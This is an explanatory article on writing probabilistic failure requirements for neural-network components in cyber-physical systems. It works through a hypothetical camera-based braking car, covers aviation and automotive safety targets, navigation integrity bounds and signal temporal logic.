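# Probabilistic specifications for learned components in cyber-physical systems

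## What a bound on failure probability asks of a component

A probabilistic specification limits how often a machine, or one part of it, is allowed to fail. Engineers use one when they can't guarantee that the part will never fail. This situation has become common in cars, aircraft and drones, because some of their software now consists of neural networks trained on examples instead of rules written by a programmer.

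These machines are cyber-physical systems. The glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as a system that integrates computation with physical processes and whose behaviour depends on both. Sensors measure the surroundings, software estimates their state and chooses a response, and motors or brakes carry it out, as Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies. The response changes the surroundings, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop. For example, when a gust lifts a quadcopter that is holding a height of 10 metres, the barometer reading changes, the controller reduces the throttle, and the new height determines the next reading.

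A learned component is a part of a cyber-physical system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. It often sits at the start of the control loop, where it turns a camera image into something the rest of the software can use. Engineers specify what the whole system should do in terms of its signals, which are real-valued quantities that change over time, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle. A run is a record of all the signals from the start to the end of a drive, flight or simulation. Some authors call it a "trace" or "trajectory".

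### A car that brakes on a camera's estimate

A hypothetical car has one forward camera. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from the latest image, and a controller brakes based on that estimate. Researchers study similar systems. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a simulated benchmark in which one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and a second network sets the brakes, also 20 times a second.

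Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary car, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second squared, about the figure in that benchmark. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The designers want it to stop with more than 2 metres to spare, so they program the controller to brake fully once the estimated distance is 29 metres or less, and to keep braking until the car stops.

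Now assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre. In the last frame before braking starts, the estimate is above 29 metres, so the true distance is above 28. One frame later the car has moved 1 metre, so the true distance is still above 27. Stopping takes 25 metres, which leaves more than 2. The controller cannot fail to start braking, because the estimate is 29 metres or less whenever the true distance is 28 or less. This completes the proof about the controller without using any facts about images, and the remaining difficulty is justifying the assumption that the error never exceeds 1 metre.

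That assumption is harder to satisfy in the loop than a test on stored photographs would suggest. Braking tips the nose of the car down and the camera with it. According to *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026), a tilt of 2° can put the estimated distance off by more than 10% at typical following distances. At 29 metres that is about 3 metres, three times the allowance, and the error occurs when the driver is already braking. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

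Real cars depend on cameras in a similar way. In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) escalated a probe into 3.2 million Teslas with the company's camera-based driver-assistance system (Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026). The agency was concerned about glare, dust and other things that impair the camera's view. In many of the crashes the agency reviewed, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

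### Why nobody can prove the 1-metre claim

A formal proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They doubt that engineers can write the property for many learned components, since nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, "looks like a pedestrian". *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a software toolkit for testing systems with learned components, raises the same problem and therefore checks the behaviour of the closed loop instead. The property is easier to write for a component that estimates distance, for example "estimate and true distance differ by at most 1 metre". But proving it would require an environment model that covers every image the camera could deliver, paired with the true distance at that moment, and no equation defines that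 set.

Geometry also limits how accurately a network can estimate distance from a single image. In a simple camera model, a vehicle of width W at distance Z produces an image of width f × W / Z, where f is a constant of the camera. A vehicle 1.80 metres wide at 30 metres therefore looks as wide as a similar one 1.98 metres wide at 33 metres. Any network that receives the same picture in both cases returns the same estimate, so it cannot be within 1 metre of the true distance in both. Its error is at least 1.5 metres in one of them, however long it is trained.

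Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call the task "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Modern networks compensate by learning which sizes and perspectives usually go with which distances. This works well until the scenes change. For example, early models trained on indoor pictures failed on driving scenes.

A real image contains other clues, such as the road surface or the number plate. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, use the plate because US rules keep the height of its characters between 63 and 72 millimetres, whereas vehicle widths vary by tens of per cent. But each clue requires its own assumption. Using one national average for character height would make the distance wrong by up to about 12% in some states, and a plate covered in mud gives no distance.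 A proof of the 1-metre claim would have to assume that none of these problems occur.

Researchers can still prove something if they replace the camera with a learned image generator. Akinwande and colleagues trained one that draws the image for each distance and speed, with a few adjustable conditions such as lighting, and then analysed the car together with the generator. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The proofs cover every lighting condition in the generator's range, but no formal result connects the generator to a physical camera, as the researchers point out.

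In their results, a larger network was more accurate on average but much harder to analyse. Ten hours of computing settled only 10 cells for this network, which had a mean distance error of 0.17 metres, against 120 for a small network with a mean error of 0.38 metres. For both networks, the worst error was far greater than the mean.

Sadigh and Kapoor write in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* that it is "almost impossible to guarantee a prediction system that works perfectly at all times". They therefore propose a formal logic whose basic statements include probabilities, so that the requirement includes the permitted rate of error.

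### The five parts of a probabilistic requirement

The network in the braking car is a fixed function that always gives the same estimate for the same image. Zheng and colleagues call learned components inherently stochastic, which fits some of the large models they have in mind but not this network. Its chance of failure comes from which roads, vehicles and weather the car happens to meet. A requirement that leaves out this source of chance is incomplete, and the omission is easy to make.

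In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator's rule much like this for a car with emergency braking: the car must never get closer than x metres to the vehicle in front "in at least y% of cases with z confidence". The rule specifies the event, the percentage and the confidence level, but leaves open what counts as a case and who chooses the cases. Vin and colleagues have to settle this themselves, using a program that draws a starting scene at random and a simulator that draws what happens next.

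For the illustrative car, a full requirement could read as follows. *When the car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 72 km/h, in the mix of roads, traffic, weather and light that the fleet meets in a year of service, the gap stays above 2 metres until the car has stopped, with probability at least 0.9999 per approach. Test evidence must support this at a confidence level of 95%.*

| Part | Wording in the car's requirement |
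|---|---|
| Event, defined on signals | the gap stays above 2 metres until the car has stopped |
| Exposure | one approach to a stopped vehicle |
| Probability distribution over situations | the mix of roads, traffic, weather and light in a year of service |
| Probability threshold | at least 0.9999, so at most 1 approach in 10,000 may fail |
| Confidence level | 95%, for the test evidence |

In symbols, the first four parts of the requirement are P(gap(t) > 2 m at every time t of the approach) ≥ 0.9999, where P is the probability over approaches from the stated mix. Anyone with the record of an approach can check whether the gap stayed above 2 m throughout, and the rest of the requirement specifies how often it must do so.

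The claim "the system works with probability 0.9999" does not define failure. The team that built the network may count every distance estimate that is off by more than 1 metre, while the team that built the brakes may count collisions. Either team can count a failure that the other does not. For example, an estimate that is 5 metres too short is a failure by the first definition, but its only effect is that the car brakes early.

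The number 1 in 10,000 has almost no meaning without the exposure. If each car makes ten such approaches and drives for 400 hours a year, one failure in 10,000 approaches is one per car in a thousand years, one in 10,000 hours is one per car in 25 years, and one in 10,000 camera frames is about eight per car per day. The Tesla probe's nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles likewise give no failure probability, since nobody has published how often those cars came up behind another vehicle in glare. The count itself may be too low. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a passage in which the agency suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

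People most often forget the distribution of operating conditions, which alone can determine whether a component meets its bound. Suppose the braking car fails in 1 approach in 100,000 in ordinary light and in 1 in 100 when low sun shines into the lens. If low sun accompanies 0.5% of approaches, the overall failure probability is 0.995 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.01, or about 6 in 100,000, and the car meets the bound. If low sun accompanies 2% of approaches, the probability is about 21 in 100,000 and the same car exceeds it. Even in the first case, the overall probability is an average. About five of every six failures occur in low sun, and a driver who commutes into the sunrise faces a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each such approach.

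A requirement with no threshold ("with high probability") gives a tester nothing to decide, because 0.99 and 0.999999 are both high.

Unlike the other four, the confidence level describes the evidence. The 0.9999 is a property that the car either has or lacks, whereas the 95% is how often the test procedure would give a correct bound if the testers repeated the whole data collection. Designers can leave out the confidence level while the requirement is only a target, but its absence matters once somebody claims to have met the target. The claim "we tested it and it meets 0.9999" might rest on only 1,000 test approaches without a failure. A car that fails in 1 approach in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, would pass that test with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

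A worst-case requirement for the same car is that the gap stays above 2 metres in every approach at up to 72 km/h. It specifies the event and the situations that count, but no exposure, distribution, threshold or confidence level. One bad approach refutes it, however rare such approaches are. Where engineers can prove such a requirement, it is better than a probabilistic one, since it protects the sunrise commuter as well as everyone else and does not depend on traffic statistics. They can prove one for the controller in the example, using the 29-metre argument, and Vin and colleagues likewise suggest that engineers may be able to prove their controller's contract outright, because it does not depend on the environment. They cannot do this for the camera network, so the worst-case requirement for the whole car is either unprovable or true only under an assumption, such as the 1-metre bound,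 that will sometimes fail on the road.

A probability threshold leaves two kinds of uncertainty in place, which Khan and colleagues call aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness within the model: if low sun accompanies 0.5% of approaches, nobody can foresee whether the next approach will have it. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is doubt about the model itself, such as whether the share is really 0.5% or 2%. Better records can reduce this doubt, but they will never make the next approach predictable.

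## Choosing the failure event, the exposure and the threshold

Under the braking car's requirement, an approach fails if the gap shrinks to 2 metres or less before the car stops. Its designers could instead have written a requirement for the camera network alone, for example that its distance estimate be within 1 metre of the true distance in 9,999 frames out of 10,000. That version is easier to test because it needs only recorded images and measured distances, but whether meeting it keeps people safe depends on the rest of the car.

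### Component errors and system hazards

The emergency-braking design of Vin and colleagues takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. If any two readings are within 1 metre of the truth, so is the median, because it is either one of those two or lies between them. The camera can therefore be 20 metres off without consequence when the radar and laser are both within 1 metre. In the illustrative car, which has only a camera, the same error can cause a collision.

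The camera in the three-sensor car still matters when the radar or the laser may be inaccurate. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only when the car in front has at least a certain width, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only when there is no rain or snow. In rain, the median may therefore depend on the camera. A useful requirement would bound the camera's error in rain, in snow and behind narrow vehicles. An average over all driving would consist mostly of frames in which the other two sensors compensate for the camera's errors.

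Aircraft engineers find the events that matter through a functional hazard assessment, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Early in the design, they list what each function of the aircraft does and work out how its loss or malfunction would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Each harmful outcome becomes a "failure condition" with a severity, which determines how rare the condition has to be. The FAA warns that conditions that are minor on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. For the braking car, an estimate 1 metre too long uses up the margin but leaves the gap above 2 metres. Brakes that need an extra half metre to stop the car also leave the gap above 2 metres. Together, the two errors can leave a gap of only 1.5 metres.

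The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. A neural network that misses a car in low sun may have no fault in this sense, since the chip works and the program runs as written. The regulation puts missed detections and sunlight under "operational safety", separately from the "functional safety" of malfunctioning parts. A limit on "failures per hour" that uses this definition therefore leaves out most of what can go wrong with the camera. An event defined on signals, such as the gap falling to 2 metres, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the cause.

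### How many bad frames make a failure

A frame is bad if the estimate is more than 1 metre too long. The arithmetic in the earlier proof, which used a 29-metre trigger and 1 metre of travel between frames, also shows how many bad frames the car can tolerate.

In the first frame where the car should brake, the true distance is between 28 and 29 metres, and a small, permitted error can push the estimated distance above 29. In the next frame the true distance is between 27 and 28 metres, so only a bad frame can prevent braking. If that happens, the car starts to brake between 26 and 27 metres and stops with a gap of 1 to 2 metres. So one bad frame, if it is this second frame, can violate the 2-metre requirement.

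A collision takes longer. The car has to miss four frames, with errors of more than 1, 2 and 3 metres in the last three. The component has to fail in three consecutive frames if the designers choose "collision" as the event, but in only one if they choose "gap of 2 metres or less".

Estimates that are too short cause a different hazard. The controller keeps braking once it has started, so a single estimate of 29 metres on an empty road brings the car to a full stop, perhaps with a lorry behind it. The designers could require two consecutive short estimates before braking, but this delays braking by one frame, so they would have to raise the trigger distance from 29 to 30 metres to keep the original guarantee. An estimate that is too long also does more harm under this rule, because one such frame between two good ones restarts the count and the car loses 2 metres instead of 1. The persistence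 condition therefore reduces false braking but weakens the protection against late braking, and a complete requirement needs a separate limit for each.

### Converting between frames, hours and approaches

If each of n frames is bad with probability q, and the frames are independent, the probability of at least one bad frame is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

A network that processes 10 frames a second handles 36,000 in an hour. If the error rate per frame, q, is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of bad frames in that hour is 3.6 and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−3.6), or about 97%. To bring the hourly probability down to 1 in 10,000, q would have to be about 3 in a billion.

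Independence is a poor assumption for video, since frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If glare spoils one estimate, it will probably spoil the next. A simple model has two states, good and bad. Suppose a bad frame is followed by another with probability r = 0.95, so a bad spell lasts 20 frames, or 2 seconds, on average. If 1 frame in 10,000 is still bad overall, the network still has 3.6 bad frames an hour, but only 3.6 / 20 = 0.18 bad spells. The probability of at least one bad spell in an hour is then about 16%.

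Correlation makes the hourly figure look better, but it almost eliminates the benefit of a persistence condition. If the event is three bad frames in a row and frames are independent, the probability that a given three are all bad is q³, or one in a trillion, which gives about 4 in 100 million per hour. In the correlated model, a spell of bad frames lasts at least three frames with probability r² = 0.90, so nearly every spell counts as a failure event.

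| How the bad frames are spread (1 in 10,000 in each case) | At least one bad frame in an hour | At least three in a row in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97% | about 4 in 100 million |
| In spells of 20 frames on average | 16% | 15% |
| All in one hour out of 10,000, every frame of it bad | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last row could describe a dirty lens or a camera that has come loose. If the correlation between frames is unknown, a per-frame rate q implies only that the probability of at least one bad frame in n lies between q and nq (or 1, if nq exceeds 1), so an engineer who has only the per-frame rate must use nq. Anybody who claims credit for a persistence condition should measure how long runs of bad frames last, because assuming that frames are independent changes the right-hand column by a factor of several million.

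The same happens in a single approach. If the frame between 27 and 28 metres is bad with probability 1 in 10,000, the car can break its 2-metre requirement at about that rate. If frames are independent, the probability of the three bad frames needed for a collision is 1 in a trillion. With r = 0.95, it is 9 in 100,000, only slightly lower than the probability of one bad frame.

A per-frame error rate also does not show which frames the errors occur in. The illustrative car drives 400 hours a year at 20 frames a second, which makes 28.8 million frames, and comes up to a stopped vehicle ten times. If its network gave a badly wrong estimate in the four decisive frames of every approach and a perfect one in all other frames, the car would hit every stopped vehicle, although the network would be wrong in only 40 frames a year and right in more than 99.9998% of them.

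The approach is a better exposure for this hazard because that is when the car needs the estimate. Safety engineers call such an occasion a demand. Similarly, the FAA sets its limits for aircraft as averages per flight hour, but calls for exposure time in flight cycles where failures depend on take-offs and landings.

Exposure also includes the time a defect stays unnoticed. For a hidden failure that would matter only if another one followed, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate times the time the failure can stay hidden is at most 1/1000. Suppose the car's camera mount bends about once in 100,000 hours. If the car checks its alignment at the start of every one-hour trip, the product is 1 in 100,000. If a mechanic checks it once a year, after 400 hours of driving, the product is 4 in 1,000, which exceeds the FAA's limit.

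### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known threshold in safety engineering is the FAA's limit on the probability of catastrophic failure conditions in large aircraft. It is part of a scale in which the permitted probability falls as severity rises.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | on the order of 10⁻³ or less |
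| Major | much less safety margin, possibly injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Europe uses the same 10⁻⁹ for large aeroplanes, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company. Regulators derived the number from the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were caused by system failures, so the objective for all systems together became one accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹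 per hour.

The 100 is a round guess, so the resulting 10⁻⁹ per hour is a convention with a sensible order of magnitude. The FAA treats it as a convention, so a calculated probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and meeting the figures provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The verbal definition behind the number is that the condition should not occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, 10⁻⁹ per hour gives an expected 0.06 occurrences of any one condition, which fits the definition. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, the expected number of accidents would be six.

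No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA also does not normally make an exception because a calculation shows that the failure is rare. If one wrong output from a network could destroy the aircraft, a low measured error rate would therefore not normally be enough to justify the design. Engineers would usually need a second, different means of catching the error.

The other rule covers errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA expects engineers to consider these errors but does not assign them a probability per hour. Instead, for complex systems where nobody can test every state, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means prescribed planning, reviews and tests whose rigour increases with the severity of a malfunction. The industry's document for software, DO-178C, defines levels of rigour, but meeting the strictest level does not establish a failure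 rate for a program. A network's misreading of an unusual runway marking is an error of this kind, because every copy of the network will misread the same image. Engineers dispute whether such errors can have a meaningful probability.

The FAA also avoids numerical probabilities where it cannot say which situations to average over. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine how likely each scenario is, and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a mistake by the crew or a mechanic either. Both cases are relevant to a camera on a public road, which encounters at least as wide a variety of situations. If nobody can defend the distribution of situations in a probabilistic requirement, it may be more honest to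 require a design feature than to specify a small probability.

### Targets for hardware that wears out

Two industrial standards also have numerical targets that people often borrow for learned components. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for systems that have to act at most once a year and another for systems that have to act more often or continuously.

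| Level | Probability of failure when needed, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The choice of column greatly changes the braking car's SIL. Its 1 failure in 10,000 approaches looks like SIL 3 or 4 in the column for rare demands, but ten approaches a year is too many for that column. Ten approaches in 400 hours of driving, at 1 failure in 10,000, make 2.5 failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. Even the hourly figure makes a system that is needed only ten times a year look better than it should, because it includes the hours when the system wasn't needed.

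ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for road vehicles. Its strictest class, ASIL D, has a target of less than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. The target for classes C and B is less than 10⁻⁷, though for B it is only a recommendation.

In both standards, the hourly targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a transistor that burns out or a memory cell that flips. Manufacturers know the failure rates of these parts from long experience, and two copies of a part fail at different times. For software, both standards list methods to use at each level, such as design rules, reviews and tests. A car maker can show that the computer that runs the camera network meets the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is useful evidence that the network's arithmetic is correct, but the network may still misjudge the distance on every sunny winter morning. Statements like "the perception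 system is ASIL D" are therefore ambiguous, and a buyer should ask whether the hourly figure includes wrong estimates from a working computer.

### Thresholds for automated driving

The European Commission's 2022 regulation is closer to what someone writing a requirement for a learned component needs, because it covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle, including errors that occur without a fault. It leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must take into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport by human drivers.

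The footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour counts deaths from every cause, so the manufacturer can't copy it into the camera's requirement. For the braking car, the permitted 1 failure in 10,000 approaches amounts to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, 25 times the footnote's figure. But a failure is a gap of 2 metres or less, and most of these hurt nobody. If 1 in 250 were fatal, the hazard would contribute 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the total. Whether a tenth is a fair share depends on how many other hazards the car has. The manufacturer would also need crash data to estimate what fraction of failures are fatal.

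A per-hour threshold allows slower vehicles more deaths over the same distance. A threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows a shuttle travelling at 25 kilometres an hour 4 deaths per billion kilometres, but a motorway coach travelling at 100 kilometres an hour only 1.

At a fixed hourly threshold, the expected number of deaths also rises as fleets grow. The EU has capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean about one expected death every two years. In March 2026 the Commission decided in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) to lift the cap for automated valet parking, with additional technical requirements for that use, but it left the footnote unchanged.

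Alongside this aggregate figure, the 2022 regulation has requirements with no probability in them. An automated vehicle must avoid a collision with a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, provided nobody has cut in between. When somebody does cut in, the vehicle's duty to avoid a collision depends on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. For ordinary vehicles the Commission's values follow

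time to collision ≥ v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.1 s + 0.15 s,

where v is the closing speed. The first term is the time needed at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and the others allow for reaction and for the brakes to build up. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds. If the other driver cuts in later than that, the regulation no longer presumes that the vehicle can avoid the crash.

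This is a good way to define an event for a learned component too, because it separates cases where success was physically impossible from those where the system could have succeeded. Engineers can learn something about the system from failures in the second group. The Commission adds that the cut-in limits apply "independently of environmental conditions". Read literally, this requires the sensors to meet the limits even in the worst fog and glare, which no camera can do by itself.

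The newer United Nations rules state the criterion in words. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted identical rules for automated driving under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The central principle of the January draft was that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes drafts that rely on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after sale.

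To derive a threshold from this wording, a manufacturer has to measure the human driver over the same exposure as the machine. Accident statistics are the obvious source, but they include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, who are not competent and careful. A threshold equal to the average human accident rate is therefore too lenient for the UN principle, by a factor that depends on the share of accidents those drivers cause. The EU footnote's 10⁻⁷ has the same weakness because it comes from accident data.

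### Satellite navigation as a worked example

Aviation already has a probability bound on the error of a real-valued signal, and pilots rely on it in low cloud. A receiver that guides an aircraft down to a runway calculates its position from satellite signals and corrections. The position is always a little wrong. The requirement, in the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), limits how often it may be dangerously wrong without a warning. For an approach with a decision height of 200 feet, it has four parts:

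- The alert limit is the largest tolerable error, 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally.
- The protection level is a bound on the current error, which the receiver recalculates continuously.
- The time to alert, 6 seconds, is how soon the pilot must have a warning once the error is out of tolerance.
- The integrity risk is the permitted probability of an error beyond the alert limit with no warning in time, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

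The receiver cannot measure its own error without knowing its true position, but it can estimate the spread of possible errors from the satellites' geometry and data from ground monitoring stations. In systems that broadcast this data by satellite, the vertical protection level is 5.33 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the vertical error. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁷, half of the permitted risk. If σ is 5 metres, the protection level is 27 metres, below the alert limit of 35, and the approach can continue. If σ grows to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the receiver warns the pilot, even if the actual error is only 3 metres.

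The 5.33 depends on treating each approach as a single draw from the error distribution. This is the usual simplification because an approach lasts about 150 seconds and satellite errors change slowly. For cruise and simpler approaches, the requirement is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the usual derivation assumes that errors become independent every 6 minutes, which gives ten draws an hour. Half of the risk divided among ten draws is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per draw, and the corresponding multiplier for the horizontal error is 6.18. If errors were independent every second, there would be 3,600 draws and the multiplier would be about 7.07. Because the normal distribution falls off so quickly, a 360-fold error in the assumed correlation time changes the bound by only 14%.

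A separate limit covers warnings that interrupt an approach unnecessarily. The permitted probability of losing the service is 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Without this limit, a receiver could meet its integrity requirement by warning the pilot constantly.

The same four parts apply to the camera. The alert limit would be 1 metre, the error the braking controller can tolerate. The network would have to supply a protection level with every estimate, for example "31 metres, at most 0.8 too long", and the car would brake as a precaution when the level exceeded 1 metre. The time to alert would be a single frame, since one bad frame at the decisive moment would violate the 2-metre requirement. The car would travel 120 metres in the 6 seconds allowed for a pilot's receiver. The permitted risk would be 1 in 10,000 per approach, and a second limit would apply to needless braking.

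The basis for σ does not carry over from navigation systems to the camera. Designers of navigation systems know the physical sources of error, such as signal delay in the upper atmosphere, and continuously measure these errors with ground stations at known positions. They also inflate σ until the normal curve covers the tails of the errors they have observed. No station measures the camera's error on every road, and large errors may not become rare as quickly as they do in a normal distribution. A network may be within 0.3 metres on almost every image and 15 metres off on a few. Multiplying its standard deviation by 5.33 would then give a number unrelated to a probability of 10⁻⁷. The structure of the navigation requirement is worth copying, but the multiplier needs new evidence.

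### Guidance written for learned components

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to address the gap between hardware targets and software methods. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. EASA wants applicants to give quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The permitted probability of failure still comes from the safety assessment of the aircraft function the network serves. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

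SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint group in 2019 to produce ARP6983/ED-324 for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It is a process standard, like DO-178C, and covers how to develop such a product and document the work.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, then show with data and tests that the system meets them. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor EASA's 2024 paper sets a numerical target comparable to the 10⁻⁸ of ASIL D. A team that needs a target for its camera network must therefore work it out from the hazard, the exposure and the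 protection that the rest of the vehicle provides.

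## Writing the requirement in a temporal logic with probabilities

The English requirement for the braking car, "The gap stays above 2 metres until the car has stopped", is ambiguous. It does not specify whether the rule covers the instant of stopping, or what follows if the vehicle ahead drives off and the car never has to stop. Engineers who want a program to check such a requirement, or to compute a plan that satisfies it, write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For cyber-physical systems, they usually use signal temporal logic (STL), whose basic statements are inequalities on real-valued signals. Several extensions add probabilities to STL in different places, and the placement changes what the formula means.

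### Signal temporal logic and the robustness degree

The smallest STL formula is a predicate such as gap > 2 m. To evaluate this one, a program computes h = gap − 2 and checks whether h is positive. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ ("not", "and" and "or") combine predicates as in ordinary logic. Three more operators refer to time: G for "globally" (at every moment of a window), F for "in the future" (at some moment of the window) and U for "until". In G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m), the subscript is the window in seconds, counted from the moment the program evaluates the formula.

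Because windows start from the current moment, operators can be nested. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control With Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example G₀₋₄F₃₋₆π, which requires that, for every step from 0 to 4, the predicate π hold at some point 3 to 6 steps later. Checking this formula requires the signal up to step 4 + 6 = 10.

A car that stops 2.01 metres away gets the same yes-or-no verdict as one that stops 5 metres away. STL therefore also has a robustness degree, which measures how far a signal is from changing the verdict. It is positive if the formula holds and negative if it does not. Programs compute it from the innermost parts of the formula outwards.

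| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness degree at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate h > 0 | h is positive at t | the value of h at t |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | minus the degree of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two degrees |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two degrees |
| G φ | φ holds at every moment of the window | the smallest degree of φ in the window |
| F φ | φ holds at some moment of the window | the largest degree of φ in the window |
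| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some moment of the window, and φ holds until then | the best moment's score, which is the smaller of ψ's degree then and φ's smallest degree until then |

For G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m), the degree is the smallest gap in the window minus 2 metres. Ten seconds is long enough for a car that starts 100 metres away at 72 km/h to stop, since it drives for 3.6 seconds and then brakes for 2.5. If every estimate is within 1 metre of the truth, the car stops with 2 to 5 metres left, so the degree is between 0 and 3. One bad frame at the wrong moment can lower it to between −1 and 0. A degree of 1.4 means that the gap could have been up to 1.4 metres smaller throughout and the car would still have passed.

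The result can be read clearly as a distance only when all the predicates share a unit. If the requirement also limits deceleration, the rule for "and" takes the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second squared. The sign of the result is still correct, but its size depends on the choice of units.

Translating the English sentence directly gives (gap > 2 m) U₀₋₁₀ (speed = 0), where U means "until". This formula has two flaws. First, papers define U differently. Farahani and colleagues' definition requires the gap to exceed 2 metres only before the car stops, whereas Sadigh and Kapoor's also requires it at the moment the car stops, when the gap is smallest. At 20 samples a second the car moves only 1 centimetre in its last step, but at one sample a second it could move 4 metres. Second, the formula fails if the car never stops, even if it keeps going because the road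 ahead has cleared. G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m) avoids both problems, because a stopped car keeps its gap unless the other vehicle reverses.

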